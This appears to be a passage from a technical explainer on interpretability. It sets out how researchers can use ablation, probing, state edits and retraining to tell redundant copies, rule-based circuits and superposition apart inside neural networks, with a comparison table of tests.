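Comparing the same architecture trained at two dropout rates can show whether training caused the redundancy. By the argument from memorising networks, a network needs four copies at a dropout rate of 0.3, and seven at 0.5, to keep the chance of losing them all below about 1%. If training caused the redundancy, the flat start of the ablation curve should therefore be longer at the higher rate.

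The rest of the curve is less informative. Suppose 90% of the units are missing. The error rate would be 1.3% if stronger dropout doubled the copy network to 2,000 copies, of which 200 would remain. It would also be 1.3% if stronger dropout halved the number of interfering features in the superposition network, where 100 units would remain with 20 features, or if it doubled the number of rules. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to count the copies, features or rules directly.

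Other training settings also create copies. Weight decay is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If $k$ equal contributions have to add up to 1, each is $1/k$ and the sum of their squares is

$$k\cdot\frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{1}{k}$$

Ten small copies therefore incur a tenth of the weight-decay penalty of one large one. Schiffman observed the effect in small transformers that added modulo 53. Shortly after they learned to generalise, the subspace that carried the computation had about 15 dimensions. With continued weight decay it grew to about 50, close to the maximum of 52 (26 possible frequencies with two dimensions each). The number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed, but the number that had to be removed before the network failed rose sharply. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after generalisation, the subspace stayed small.

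The algorithm was the same kind of rotation throughout, so ablating these networks at different times would reveal different amounts of redundancy in one mechanism. But retraining can also change the algorithm, so a difference between two trained networks is hard to interpret.

### The tests side by side

The table gives the expected result of each test for the three constructed networks. Real networks often mix the mechanisms, so their results can match more than one column.

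| Test | Separate rules | One model in superposition | Copies of one answer | Where researchers used it or something close | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut other active features from 40 to 10, with 100 units left | Stays at 5.7% errors | Falls to 0.08% | Stays at 5.7% | TaxiGPT, by removing noise from the position code | Simpler inputs may also be easier for rules |
| Sort damage by input | Follows regions that one can name in advance | No such regions | No such regions | Arithmetic (Nikankin and colleagues); Othello-GPT (Singh and colleagues) | Neurons tuned to parts of a shared state look like rules |
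| Read an unrelated feature from one unit | 50% right | 56% right | 50% right | TaxiGPT, for a whole layer | It tests storage, and untrained networks also carry information |
| Damage the supply of half the units | Harms only the rules that use the damaged input | No separate supply, so both halves suffer | One half errs 5.7% of the time, the other 0.02% | TaxiGPT's earlier positions; the name task (Schiffman) | A source that later layers can read again looks like a spare copy |
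| Edit the shared state | No single place to edit | All dependent answers change | All copies change with their source | Othello-GPT; TaxiGPT; verb number (Schiffman) | Rules can build the state, and a late edit may supply the answer itself |
| Try unfamiliar inputs | Errors rise where the rules don't apply | Errors rise when more features are active | Little change if the earlier stage still works | TaxiGPT; mazes (Fang and Rajan) | Interference looks like missing knowledge |
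| Retrain with another dropout rate | Slope may change | Fewer features, gentler slope | More copies, longer flat start | Networks that memorised labels; weight decay (Schiffman) | All three curves can shift by the same amount |

### An order for running them

Before any of these tests, it is worth checking whether the ablation removed information. In addition to the usual comparison with random neurons, Yavuz recommends replacing the activity with values from other inputs of the same kind, and reporting both how many neurons are enough for the effect and the margin of the intact model. If replacement does no harm, as with the 12 neurons in the capitals experiment, the ablation curve measures the damage done by an unnatural value.

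Researchers can first sort the ablation damage by input, since this reuses results they already have. Reading features from units and layers also takes little extra work, because it needs only recorded activity, and it can suggest a candidate for the shared state, such as a board, a position or a sum.

The next step is to edit that candidate, ideally in a case where the correct output also depends on something the edit leaves unchanged. This is the most informative test for distinguishing rules from a world model. If several outputs change correctly together, the network uses a shared state, and any neurons that earlier looked like rules may be building or reading that state. If the edit fails, it may be because the probe found the wrong directions or because later layers restored the old value.

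Tests on unfamiliar inputs come after the state edit, because a failure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the network has a usable state. If the network fails on these inputs, reducing the other active features, or removing their effect on the state, shows whether interference caused the failure. Ablating separate sources of the same information is useful when an ablation does surprisingly little harm and someone suspects redundant copies. Retraining comes last because it requires a full training run and produces a different network from the one being studied.
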